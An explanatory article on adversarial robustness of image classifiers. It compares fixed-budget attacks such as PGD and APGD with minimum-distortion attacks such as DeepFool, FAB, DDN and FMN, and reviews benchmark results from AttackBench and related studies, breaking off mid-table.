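# Does adversarial training with a fixed perturbation budget hold up against minimum-distortion attacks?

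## What do fixed-budget attacks, minimum-distortion attacks and adversarial training do?

An image classifier takes an image as a list of pixel values, returns a score for each class, and predicts the class with the highest score. An adversarial example is an input altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that the classifier gets it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) changed the prediction of GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, by shifting each pixel value by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

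Adversarial training is a common defence in which an attack alters the training images and the classifier learns to label the altered versions correctly. The attack may change each image by no more than a set amount, called the perturbation budget (written ε). A fixed-budget attack searches for any change within a given budget that causes an error. A minimum-distortion attack has no preset limit and searches for the smallest change that causes an error. Some papers call it a minimum-norm or minimal-perturbation attack.

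Adversarial training usually uses fixed-budget attacks, so a classifier could in principle learn to resist those and little else. Whether it also resists minimum-distortion attacks is partly a question of definitions and partly one of experiment, and nearly all the experiments use image classifiers.

### Measuring a change

An attack adds a change δ to an image x, producing the altered image x + δ. Researchers measure the size of δ with an ℓp norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any pixel, the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of entries that changed.

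A perturbation budget has to specify a norm, because the same change can have very different sizes under different norms. Changing each of 100 pixels by 0.1, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, gives a perturbation with ℓ∞ size 0.1, ℓ2 size 1 and ℓ1 size 10. Turning a single pixel from black to white has size 1 under all three norms, so it matches the first change in ℓ2 but is ten times larger in ℓ∞ and ten times smaller in ℓ1.

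On MNIST, a set of greyscale handwritten digits, papers typically use ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 or 0.3. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual values are 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, where 1/255 is one step of an 8-bit colour channel. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) listed these values and said they knew of no published reasons for choosing them.

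Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that any budget relies on the assumption that a small change does not alter an image's true class. This assumption fails if the budget is large enough. An attack that may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image into a uniform grey, which no classifier could label. Carlini and colleagues also concede that ℓp budgets match real threats poorly, but defend these budgets as precise enough to test a claim against. They think a model that fails under small ℓp changes will almost certainly fail under more realistic ones.

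### The two attack problems

Let y be the correct class, f(x) the predicted class and θ the parameters of the classifier. The loss L(θ, x, y) measures how badly the classifier does on x. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct class. A fixed-budget attack tries to solve

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

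and a minimum-distortion attack tries to solve

$$d^*(x) = \min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_p \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+\delta) \neq y.$$

In both, x + δ must remain a valid image. The nearest-error distance d*(x) is the true size of the smallest change that makes the model misclassify x. If the model already gets x wrong, d*(x) is zero. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) instead measures the distance to a change of prediction, so an image that the model already gets wrong can still have a positive distance.

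Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, treat fixed-budget and minimum-distortion attacks as versions of one problem with two conflicting goals, a bad prediction and a small change to the input. A fixed-budget attack limits the size of the change and seeks the worst prediction within that limit, so its adversarial examples tend to produce confident errors. A minimum-distortion attack seeks the smallest change that makes the prediction wrong, so its examples lie close to the decision boundary, the surface where the prediction switches between classes.

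The simplest fixed-budget attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced for the ℓ∞ norm. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and moves every pixel by the whole budget in the direction that raises the loss:

$$x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

This would be the best possible move if the loss were a linear function of the pixels. For a neural network it is only an approximation, and it gets worse as the budget grows. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

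$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

Here α is the step size and Π is the projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. For ℓ∞, this means clipping each pixel. PGD usually starts from a random point within the budget, and an evaluator can restart it several times and keep the best result.

A minimum-distortion attack has a harder job in one respect, since it has to find the boundary and also the closest part of it. For a linear classifier a formula gives the answer. Suppose a classifier with two inputs is correct whenever the score 3x₁ + 4x₂ + b is positive, and suppose the score at x is 1. The weights are w = (3, 4). To cause an error the attack has to bring the score down by 1, to the boundary. (Count a tie as an error, and ignore the limits on pixel values.) The cheapest way to do so depends on the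 norm:

| Norm | Smallest change δ | Nearest-error distance |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 1/5 |
| ℓ∞ | (−1/7, −1/7) | 1/7 |
| ℓ1 | (0, −1/4) | 1/4 |

Under ℓ2, the shortest path to the boundary runs along w, and the distance is the score divided by 5, the length of w. Under ℓ∞, each entry can change by the full budget, so the score falls by 3 + 4 = 7 for each unit of budget. Under ℓ1, the entries share the budget, so all of it goes to the entry with the larger weight. *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer, 2019) gives the general rule that the distance in ℓ2, ℓ∞ or ℓ1 is the score divided by the ℓ2, ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm of w, respectively.

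FGSM is exact for this classifier. With a budget of 0.1, it lowers the score from 1 to 0.3, so the attack fails. With a budget of 0.15, it lowers the score to −0.05, so the attack succeeds. The score reaches zero at a budget of 1/7, which is the nearest-error distance in ℓ∞.

### With exact attacks the two problems coincide

For any classifier, an exact fixed-budget attack at ε succeeds on x if and only if d*(x) ≤ ε, where d*(x) is the size of the smallest change to x that causes an error. If d*(x) ≤ ε, that change is within the budget, so an exact attack, which misses nothing, will find an error. Conversely, if the attack finds an error, the change that caused it has size at most ε, so d*(x) ≤ ε.

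Even an exact solution to the fixed-budget problem above can miss an error, because the problem maximises a loss, and the highest loss need not be an error. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Pappas and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample, illustrated here with ten classes and a budget that allows two outcomes. In the first, the correct class has probability 0.11, one wrong class has 0.09 and the others have 0.10 each, so the prediction is correct and the cross-entropy is about 2.21. In the second, the correct class has probability 0.49 and a wrong class has 0.51, so the prediction is wrong but the cross-entropy is only about 0.71. An attack that maximises cross-entropy perfectly would return the first outcome and miss the error in the second.

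Robey and colleagues prove that an attack avoids this problem if it instead maximises the margin, which is the highest score of any wrong class minus the score of the correct class. The problem never arises with only two classes, because cross-entropy then rises whenever the margin does. So the equivalence holds for a fixed-budget attack that maximises the margin exactly, but with more than two classes it can fail for one that maximises cross-entropy exactly.

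The equivalence carries over from single images to whole test sets. Robust accuracy at ε is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under every change within the budget. For n test inputs that is

$$\text{robust accuracy}(\varepsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[d^*(x_i) > \varepsilon\big],$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. Plotting this against ε gives the robustness curve. It starts at the ordinary accuracy on unaltered inputs, since the inputs that the model already gets wrong have distance zero, and it can only fall from there. (Göpfert and colleagues, who proposed the curve under this name, plotted the error rate, so theirs rises.) Two exact attacks, one from each family, would draw the same curve.

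A fixed-budget attack run once on the test set gives one point on the curve of accuracy against perturbation size, while a minimum-distortion attack gives a distance for every input and hence the whole curve. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) describes how to turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-distortion attack by binary search over the budget ε. The search shrinks ε if the attack succeeds, enlarges it if the attack fails, and stops at the smallest ε that works. This assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one, which is true of exact attacks but not always of real ones. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that on some datasets FGSM could not fool the classifier on every image, even at very large ε.

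### Adversarial training as a min-max problem

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The inner maximisation is a fixed-budget attack, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the attacked inputs. For each batch of training images, PGD searches around every image from a random starting point, then gradient descent updates the parameters using the altered images and their original labels. On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues used an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01. On CIFAR-10, they used a budget of 8 on the 0–255 scale and 7 steps of size 2.

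This procedure may not minimise the worst-case loss, since the attack changes every time the parameters do. By Danskin's theorem, the gradient at the worst-case input gives a valid descent direction for the outer problem if the loss is smooth and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition quite holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues observed that the loss on attacked inputs fell steadily during training.

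In the linear case, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that the worst ℓ∞ change within the budget lowers the score of the correct class by ε times the ℓ1 norm of w. Adversarial training thus amounts to ordinary training with that amount subtracted from every score. For w = (3, 4) and ε = 0.1, the amount is 0.7, so the example above, with its score of 1, enters the loss with a score of 0.3. The reduced score stays positive only if the nearest error is more than ε away.

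For neural networks the corresponding guarantee is conditional. If the adversarial loss, computed with the true maximum, is close to zero, then no change within the budget fools the network on those inputs, whichever kind of attack is used. But PGD only estimates the maximum. To test this estimate, Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD 100,000 times around individual images and found that the final loss values clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that a network robust to PGD would be robust to every attack that relies only on gradients of the loss. Many minimum-distortion attacks also use gradients, so the conjecture, if correct, is a reason to expect robustness to transfer at the training budget. The clustering is limited evidence, however, because Mądry and colleagues allowed that isolated maxima with much higher loss could exist, and because the loss they measured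 was cross-entropy, which the example from Robey and colleagues shows is an imperfect guide to errors.

### Real attacks give upper bounds

Nobody knows how to compute d*(x) for a large network in reasonable time. Exact verification, which proves whether an adversarial example exists within a budget, is feasible only for small networks. For larger ones, researchers have to use attacks, which can overestimate d*(x) but not underestimate it.

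When a minimum-distortion attack finds an adversarial example, the true nearest error is at that example's distance or closer. The attack may have missed a closer one, so the distance it reports is an upper bound on d*(x), as *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) states when defining the measured version of the robustness curve. A fixed-budget attack that succeeds proves that an error exists within the budget, but one that fails doesn't prove that there is none. Both kinds of attack can therefore count vulnerable inputs as robust, so measured robust accuracy is at or above the true value. A stronger attack can only lower the measured value, which is why *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) describes stronger attacks as giving a tighter upper bound.

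Suppose five inputs have true nearest-error distances of 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, where 0 means the model misclassifies the input without any perturbation. Three of these distances exceed a budget of 0.5, so robust accuracy at that budget is 3/5. Suppose a weak minimum-distortion attack finds every distance correctly except the second, where it returns 0.8 instead of 0.3. Four of the measured distances then exceed the budget, so the estimated robust accuracy is 4/5.

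| Budget ε | True robust accuracy | Weak attack reports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.2 | 4/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.5 | 3/5 | 4/5 |
| 0.7 | 2/5 | 3/5 |
| 1.0 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The mistake shows up only at budgets from 0.3 up to 0.8. Someone who compared this attack with an exact one at 0.2 or 1.0 would conclude that it was perfect. A fixed-budget attack run at 0.5 would also give 4/5 if it missed the error near the second input. Either kind of attack can miss errors, and a poor minimum-distortion attack can make a model look more robust than a good fixed-budget attack does.

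The adversarially trained networks of Mądry and colleagues show the same thing. Their MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 95.6% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3, 93.2% under PGD with 40 steps, 91.8% with 100 steps, and 89.3% with 100 steps and 20 restarts. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 87.3% on unaltered images to 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% with 20 steps. Within each series, only the attack changed, not the network or the budget. The last figures are still upper bounds, and the series don't show how far they are above the true accuracy under the strongest attack within the budget.

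An evaluator with several attacks can take the smallest distance that any of them found for each input. This is still an upper bound on the true minimum distance, and it is at least as tight as the bound from any single attack. Cinà and colleagues combine results from more than 100 attack implementations this way and use them in place of the true distance, which is unknown.

### Where a gap can come from

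Exact fixed-budget and minimum-distortion attacks agree, so the difference between the two problems cannot by itself cause a gap between a model's results under PGD and under a minimum-distortion attack. The gap can have four other causes, which need separate tests.

One is the quality of the attacks. At the same budget and in the same norm, the attack that gives the lower robust accuracy is closer to the model's true robust accuracy, and the gap measures how much the other attack missed. If a minimum-distortion attack gives the lower figure, it has searched better, but a fixed-budget attack could in principle have found the same weaknesses.

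A minimum-distortion attack on an ordinary classifier will nearly always find some error if its changes can be large enough, so its success on an input means little until someone compares the distance with the budget ε. An error at 0.31 does not contradict a claim of robustness at 0.3. It may still matter, because the training objective covers only changes within ε and does not directly favor a nearest error at 2ε over one just outside ε. Risse and colleagues found that the robustness curves of differently trained models can cross, so the model that is more robust at one budget may be less robust at another.

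The attack may also measure distance in a different norm from the one used in training. Göpfert and colleagues show that for a linear classifier, the ratio between an input's distances to the decision boundary in any two norms is the same for every input, so changing the norm only stretches or compresses the robustness curve. This ratio can vary when the boundary is curved. When they placed points around a parabola, each at ℓ2 distance 1 from it, the points' ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances differed. Carlini and colleagues argue that an attack outside the stated norm and budget does not break a defence, since the defence was not claimed to cover it, but they consider such results useful for judging the defence's practical value.

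Adversarial training also affects the model's gradients. PGD follows gradients, and training against it favors any change that stops PGD from raising the loss, whatever the reason. One possible result is gradient masking, where the model's gradients mislead attacks although adversarial examples remain within reach. A masked model can do well against the attack used in training but badly against one that searches differently. Carlini and colleagues note that an attacker who knows about the masking may get around it by using a different loss function, or by querying the model and recovering usable gradients from its predictions.

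## How do the attacks search, and are minimum-distortion attacks stronger?

The distance to the nearest error depends only on the model, the input and the norm, but the distance an attack reports also depends on how the attack searches. Minimum-distortion attacks have a harder problem to solve than fixed-budget attacks and may solve it less well, so whether they are the stronger test has to be measured. Those measurements are hard to interpret without knowing what the attacks do.

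Most of the attacks below work with the lead of the correct class,

$$g(x) = z_y(x) - \max_{j \neq y} z_j(x),$$

where z_j(x) is the score of class j. This is the margin defined earlier with its sign reversed. It is positive while the classifier is right, zero on the decision boundary and negative after an error.

### Attacks that step to the boundary

DeepFool treats the classifier as if it were linear around the current image and steps to where the boundary would then be:

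$$x^{t+1} = x^t - \frac{g(x^t)}{\|\nabla g(x^t)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x^t).$$

With more than two classes, the attack computes this step for each wrong class and takes the shortest. It repeats this until the prediction changes. For the linear classifier in the earlier example, with a score of 1 and weights (3, 4), a single step gives (−0.12, −0.16), which is exactly the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that reaches the decision boundary.

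When the boundary is curved, DeepFool can return a perturbation much larger than the minimum. Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* that after the first step, DeepFool moves toward the boundary from its current point, and nothing keeps it close to the original image.

The smallest ℓ2 change that causes an error ends exactly on the decision boundary and meets it at a right angle. Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, tested whether DeepFool's changes do the same. They gradually shrank the changes on a CIFAR-10 network. Even a slight shrinking would have undone the errors if the changes had ended on the boundary. Most errors survived until the changes were down to about 90% of their original size, so DeepFool was overshooting. They also measured the cosine of the angle between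 the change and the gradient, which is 1 when the change meets the boundary at a right angle. It was 0.89 for LeNet, a small early network, but only 0.14 and 0.21 for two larger ones.

A made-up example shows both faults. The model has two inputs, u and v, and the lead is g = 1 − u − v/2 − v². DeepFool starts at (0, 0), where the gradient is (−1, −0.5), so it steps to (0.8, 0.4). The lead there is −0.16, which is already an error, so DeepFool stops.

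| Change | (u, v) | ℓ2 distance |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | (0.80, 0.40) | 0.894 |
| DeepFool, pulled straight back to the boundary | (0.70, 0.35) | 0.784 |
| DeepFool, then one projection onto the gradient | (0.49, 0.64) | 0.805 |
| The projected change, pulled straight back to the boundary | (0.42, 0.55) | 0.694 |
| True nearest error | (0.35, 0.59) | 0.690 |

Pulling the point back removes the overshoot but keeps the wrong direction. The projection in the third row corrects the direction, and it is the step that SuperDeepFool adds. Let r be the change found so far and x⁰ the original image. SuperDeepFool replaces r with its component along the gradient at the altered image:

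$$r \leftarrow \frac{r^\top \nabla g(x^0 + r)}{\|\nabla g(x^0 + r)\|_2^2}\,\nabla g(x^0 + r).$$

If the projected point is no longer an error, the attack runs DeepFool again from there and projects again.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of combining the two steps. On CIFAR-10, DeepFool alone gave a median distance of 0.15 with 14 gradient computations per image. Running DeepFool until it found an error and then projecting once gave 0.10 with 32 computations, the best result of the combinations. Projecting three times after each DeepFool step did slightly worse than projecting once (0.14 against 0.13). They suspect that repeated projections shorten the change so much that they undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

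FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack of Croce and Hein, also starts from DeepFool's linear approximation, but it keeps the original image in every update. At each step it approximates the boundary by a flat surface. It then finds the point on that surface nearest to the current image, and the point on it nearest to the original. Writing P for this projection, the next image is a weighted average of the two:

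$$x^{t+1} = (1-\alpha)\,P(x^t) + \alpha\,P(x^0),$$

$$\alpha = \min\left\{\frac{\|P(x^t)-x^t\|_p}{\|P(x^t)-x^t\|_p + \|P(x^0)-x^0\|_p},\; \alpha_{\max}\right\}.$$

The weight α is small when the current image is already close to the surface. This keeps the next step near the current image, where the linear approximation is most accurate. The projection respects the limits on pixel values exactly, whereas DeepFool ignores them and clips afterwards. FAB also steps slightly past the surface to make sure it crosses the real boundary.

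Unlike DeepFool, FAB continues after it finds its first adversarial example. It moves the image a tenth of the way back towards the original and starts the next step from there, so it stays near the decision boundary while looking for closer adversarial examples. After its last iteration, it makes three small corrections along the line from the closest adversarial example it found to the original image. It can also restart from random points, which are half as far from the original as the closest adversarial example so far.

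Croce and Hein tested the parts of FAB separately on an MNIST network adversarially trained in ℓ∞. With the bias towards the original image, the attack beat DeepFool even without the backward move. With the backward move, removing the bias made the attack worse at the same number of restarts. FAB has no step size to tune, and multiplying all the class scores by a positive constant doesn't change its result. Such scaling can change PGD's result under its usual cross-entropy loss, which matters for networks with very large scores.

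### Attacks that adjust a penalty or a budget

The Carlini-Wagner attack turns the constraint into a penalty. In its ℓ2 form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\,\max\big(g(x+\delta),\,0\big).$$

The first term keeps the change small, and the second is positive as long as the correct class is ahead. The constant c is hard to choose. For the linear classifier with a score of 1 and weights of length 5, the minimum lies at distance 2.5c while c is below 0.08, which is too close to cause an error. From 0.08 upwards, it lies on the boundary, at distance 0.2. On a real network, however, an enormous c would make the second term dominate the distance term during the gradient steps, and the attack would end with a larger change than necessary.

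The attack handles this with a binary search over c for every image. It lowers c after a success, raises it after a failure, and reruns the whole optimisation each time. Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, give this tuning as the reason such attacks need so many steps. ALMA, a later attack, uses an augmented Lagrangian method, which adjusts the penalty during the search.

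DDN (decoupled direction and norm) has no penalty. It looks much like PGD, except that the budget changes at every step. It takes a normalised gradient step that raises the cross-entropy loss L, updates the budget, and rescales the change to exactly the new size:

$$\tilde\delta = \delta^t + \alpha\,\frac{\nabla L}{\|\nabla L\|_2}, \qquad \delta^{t+1} = \varepsilon^{t+1}\,\frac{\tilde\delta}{\|\tilde\delta\|_2},$$

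$$\varepsilon^{t+1} = \begin{cases}(1-\gamma)\,\varepsilon^t & \text{if } x+\delta^t \text{ is an error}\\ (1+\gamma)\,\varepsilon^t & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose the nearest error is at distance 0.80, the budget starts at 1, γ is 0.05, and the gradient steps find an error whenever one is within the budget. The budget falls to 0.95, 0.90, 0.86, 0.81 and then 0.77, where the attack fails. The budget then rises to 0.81, where the attack succeeds, and falls to 0.77 again. It keeps alternating between values above and below 0.80.

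FMN (fast minimum-norm), the attack that Pintor and colleagues propose, damps this oscillation by reducing γ as the search goes on. It also works in ℓ0, ℓ1 and ℓ∞, whereas DDN works only in ℓ2. Its rule for the budget has three cases:

$$\varepsilon^{t+1} = \begin{cases}\|\delta^t\|_p + \dfrac{g(x+\delta^t)}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta^t)\|_q} & \text{if it has found no error yet}\\[2ex] (1+\gamma_t)\,\varepsilon^t & \text{if it found one earlier, but } x+\delta^t \text{ is not one}\\[1ex] \min\big\{(1-\gamma_t)\,\varepsilon^t,\; \|\delta^{\text{best}}\|_p\big\} & \text{if } x+\delta^t \text{ is an error.}\end{cases}$$

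Here 1/p + 1/q = 1. The first case is DeepFool's linear estimate again. On the curved example above, FMN would set its first ℓ2 budget to 0.894, the length of DeepFool's step. The change itself then follows

$$\delta^{t+1} = \Pi\left(\delta^t - \alpha_t\,\frac{\nabla g(x+\delta^t)}{\|\nabla g(x+\delta^t)\|_2}\right),$$

where Π projects back into the current budget. Unlike DDN, FMN allows a change smaller than the budget. Pintor and colleagues argue that forcing every change to the full size hampers the search in other norms, especially sparse ones. FMN also lowers the lead g where DDN raises cross-entropy, because differences between scores suffer less from saturation, the flattening of the loss when a classifier is very confident.

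### APGD, AutoAttack and the search over ε

Fixed-budget attacks have improved too. APGD (auto-projected gradient descent) is PGD with momentum and a step size that it adjusts for itself. In ℓ∞, each iteration first takes an ordinary PGD step to a point z, then mixes that step with the previous movement:

$$z = \Pi\big(x^t + \eta_t\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big),$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + 0.75\,(z - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\big).$$

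The step size η starts large. At set checkpoints, APGD tests whether the loss is still rising. If progress has stalled, it halves the step size and returns to the best point it has found.

AutoAttack, the usual test for published defences, is a fixed-budget test that runs four attacks in sequence and counts an input as robust only if all four fail. The first is APGD on the cross-entropy loss. The second is targeted APGD, which aims at one wrong class at a time and keeps any misclassification it finds. Its loss divides a difference between class scores by a gap among the highest scores, so multiplying every score by a constant does not change it. The third is a targeted version of FAB, a minimum-distortion attack. The fourth is Square, a random search that alters square patches of the image and uses only the model's outputs, not its gradients.

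To compare the two families, an evaluator needs distances from fixed-budget attacks as well. Cinà and colleagues get them with the binary search over ε described earlier, limited to ten runs. In ℓ2 they begin at ε = 1 and halve or double it until they have one budget at which the attack succeeds and one at which it fails. If the smallest budget at which an attack succeeds is 0.3, it will succeed at 1 and 0.5 and fail at 0.25, and the seven remaining runs will narrow the answer to within about 0.002. Each run therefore gets only a tenth of the gradient steps.

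To avoid the repeated runs, Scionis and colleagues use APGD_min, a version of APGD that changes its budget during a single run. Like FMN, it estimates the first budget from the linear approximation, then shrinks the budget when the model misclassifies the input and enlarges it otherwise. The ℓ2 and ℓ∞ versions are otherwise ordinary APGD, so it is hard to classify the algorithm as either a fixed-budget or a minimum-distortion attack.

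### What happens when every attack gets the same number of queries

AttackBench, a benchmark by Cinà and colleagues, compares 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six software libraries and the original researchers' code. It allows each attack at most 2,000 forward and backward passes per image, enough for about 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. Fixed-budget attacks must fit their whole search over ε within this limit.

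The benchmark enforces the limit on passes by wrapping the model. Once an attack has used up its passes, the wrapper returns correct predictions and zero gradients, so the attack can keep running but cannot improve. The wrapper also records the closest misclassified input the attack found, because some implementations return their last point even if an earlier one was better.

Each attack then gets an optimality score, which compares its robustness curve with a combined curve, drawn from the smallest distance that any attack found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which the combined curve reaches zero, ρ the accuracy on unaltered images, A the area under the tested attack's curve up to ε₀, and A_best the area under the combined curve. The score is

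$$\text{optimality} = \frac{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A}{\rho\,\varepsilon_0 - A_{\text{best}}}.$$

The five inputs from the earlier example show how the score works. Their true distances were 0, 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and 1.4, and the weak attack returned 0.8 instead of 0.3 for the second. The area under a robustness curve is the mean distance, which is 0.64 for the true values and 0.74 for the weak attack. With ρ = 0.8 and ε₀ = 1.4, the weak attack scores (1.12 − 0.74)/(1.12 − 0.64), or about 79%, so its one error lowers its score by 21 points. On real networks the reference is the combined curve, so a score near 100% means only that no other attack in the benchmark did much better.

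Cinà and colleagues averaged the scores over five CIFAR-10 networks: an undefended one, one with certified training, one that obscures its gradients, and two with forms of adversarial training. These were the best scores of each kind:

| Norm | Best minimum-distortion attack | Best fixed-budget attack with a search over ε |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ0 | σ-zero, 98.4% | PGD-ℓ0, 66.7% |
| ℓ1 | PDPGD, 93.2% | APGD-ℓ1, 90.9% |
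| ℓ2 | DDN, 92.9% | APGD, 92.9% |
| ℓ∞ | PDPGD, 90.8% | Targeted APGD, 97.6% |

(PDPGD is a primal-dual method, σ-zero an attack built for ℓ0, and the PGD and APGD entries for ℓ0 and ℓ1 are versions adapted to those norms.)

Minimum-distortion attacks (middle column) clearly lead only in ℓ0, where the benchmark had a single fixed-budget attack to compare. The two kinds tie in ℓ2, and the fixed-budget attack is well ahead in ℓ∞, the norm that most adversarial training uses. On ImageNet, a much larger photograph dataset, the order in ℓ1 reverses, with APGD at 98.0% and PDPGD at 97.3%.

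The differences within each family are much larger. The Foolbox version of DeepFool scores 40.6% in ℓ2, less than half of DDN's score on the same problem. This low score comes partly from the network that obscures its gradients, where DeepFool scores 0.9%, but without that network its average would still be only about 50%. DeepFool also uses few of its 2,000 passes because it stops at the first error, so its score reflects its stopping rule as much as its direction of search.

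The average also doesn't show how much the ranking of attacks can change between networks. On the CIFAR-10 network trained with standard adversarial training and extra data, the best minimum-distortion and fixed-budget attacks are about a point apart. In ℓ2, ALMA scores 98.4% and targeted APGD 97.5%, while in ℓ∞ targeted APGD scores 99.8% and FMN 98.7%. On the network with obscured gradients, ALMA drops to 37.6% in ℓ2, while targeted APGD still scores 93.9%. An evaluator who chose ALMA based on the first network would have badly misjudged the second network's robustness.

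Implementations of the same attack can differ widely in strength. On the same adversarially trained network, PGD in ℓ2 scores 94.9% in the TorchAttacks library and 29.4% in AdvLib. Both versions eventually found an error for every image, but one needed far larger changes. Similarly, FMN scores 96.4% with the original code and 48.0% with Foolbox's.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these gaps to settings. On CIFAR-10, APGD scores 90.9% in ℓ1 with the original code but about 26% in the ART library. ART uses five random starts instead of one, which uses up the allowance before the search reaches small budgets. On ImageNet, the original APGD scored only 36.2% in ℓ2 and 39.1% in ℓ∞, against 95.9% and 97.0% for AdvLib. The original code maximised cross-entropy, while AdvLib used the ratio of score differences that AutoAttack uses for targeted APGD. Changing the loss function or the number of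 random starts made far more difference than switching attack types.

Nearly all of the top-ranked attacks normalise the gradient, so that its size doesn't determine the step length, and none of the winners keeps a fixed step size. Both families include attacks built this way.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared SuperDeepFool with targeted APGD at a single budget by replacing targeted APGD with SuperDeepFool in AutoAttack. They scaled down any perturbation that exceeded the ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Across six adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks, the replacement lowered measured robust accuracy on four by 0.2 to 4.2 points, left it unchanged on one, and raised it by 0.8 points on another. It also required fewer gradient computations on all six. The researchers present speed as the main benefit and report that the two attacks fooled almost the same images in a sample of 1,000, which is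 hard to reconcile with gaps of about four points on two of the networks.

### A network on which several attacks fail

The results of minimum-distortion attacks vary most in a test that Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues ran on MNIST. The network was trained with interval bound propagation, which computes the range of values each unit could take under any input change within a budget and teaches the network to classify correctly even in the worst case. This is certified training, although their paper, *SuperDeepFool*, describes the network as adversarially trained. The results below, all in ℓ2, are therefore better evidence about the attacks than about networks trained with PGD.

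| Attack | Share of inputs fooled | Median distance | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA | 100% | 1.26 | 1,000 |
| FMN | 89.08% | 1.34 | 1,000 |
| SuperDeepFool | 100% | 1.37 | 52 |
| DDN | 99.27% | 1.46 | 1,000 |
| FAB | 99.98% | 3.34 | 10,000 |
| DeepFool | 93.4% | 5.31 | 43 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 4.63% | none given | 90,000 |

All seven attacks address the same problem on the same network. ALMA found errors for every digit, at a median distance of 1.26. DeepFool's median distance is more than four times that, and the Carlini-Wagner attack fails on more than 95% of the digits despite using by far the most computation. ALMA's success on the same digits shows that the Carlini-Wagner attack missed errors that exist.

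The Carlini-Wagner attack did better on an ordinary CIFAR-10 network in the same paper, fooling it on every image at a median distance of 0.12, close to the best result of 0.09. The MNIST failure is specific to this network and these settings, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues took from an earlier paper and did not tune for the test.

The number of iterations mattered as well. When they cut FMN from 1,000 iterations to 100, its success rate fell from 89% to 67.8%. With the same cut, ALMA still fooled nearly every input, but its median distance rose fourfold. ALMA with 100 iterations would rank near DeepFool in the table. SuperDeepFool avoids this choice by running until it finds an error, and comes within 0.11 of ALMA's median at about a twentieth of the cost. (It was its inventors who ran the comparison, but they report ALMA's smaller distance plainly.)

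### Combining attacks under a query limit

Since no single attack is always the strongest, Scionis and colleagues (July 2026) looked for the best combination of attacks for a given number of queries (forward or backward passes). Their pool has seven minimum-distortion attacks, including FMN, DDN, ALMA and APGD_min. Most can restart from five random points, and all can also target each of the nine most likely wrong classes. They ran each variant for up to 1,000 queries on every image and recorded the best distance every ten queries, so they could work out what any shorter run would have found.

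A greedy algorithm then divides the queries. It starts with none assigned. At each step it considers giving more queries to one attack, computes how much this would raise the average optimality score of the combination, and divides the gain by the number of added queries:

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{optimality after} - \text{optimality before}}{\text{queries added}}.$$

At each step, the search accepts the option with the largest gain, until the allowance runs out or no option helps. Saving the result at 4,000, 8,000 and 12,000 queries gives three combinations, each extending the one before. An evaluator can start with the 4,000-query result and continue the same run if the answer is unclear.

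Scionis and colleagues chose the allocations on 17 defences and tested them on 13 others, eight for CIFAR-10 and five for ImageNet. The average optimality on the two groups differed by less than 0.4 points, so the allocations had not simply adapted to the first group. The comparison with AutoAttack, for the 12,000-query combinations, came out as follows:

| Norm | Defences where the combination matches or beats AutoAttack over the whole curve | The same at AutoAttack's standard budget | Mean robust accuracy at that budget, relative to AutoAttack |
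|---|---|---|---|
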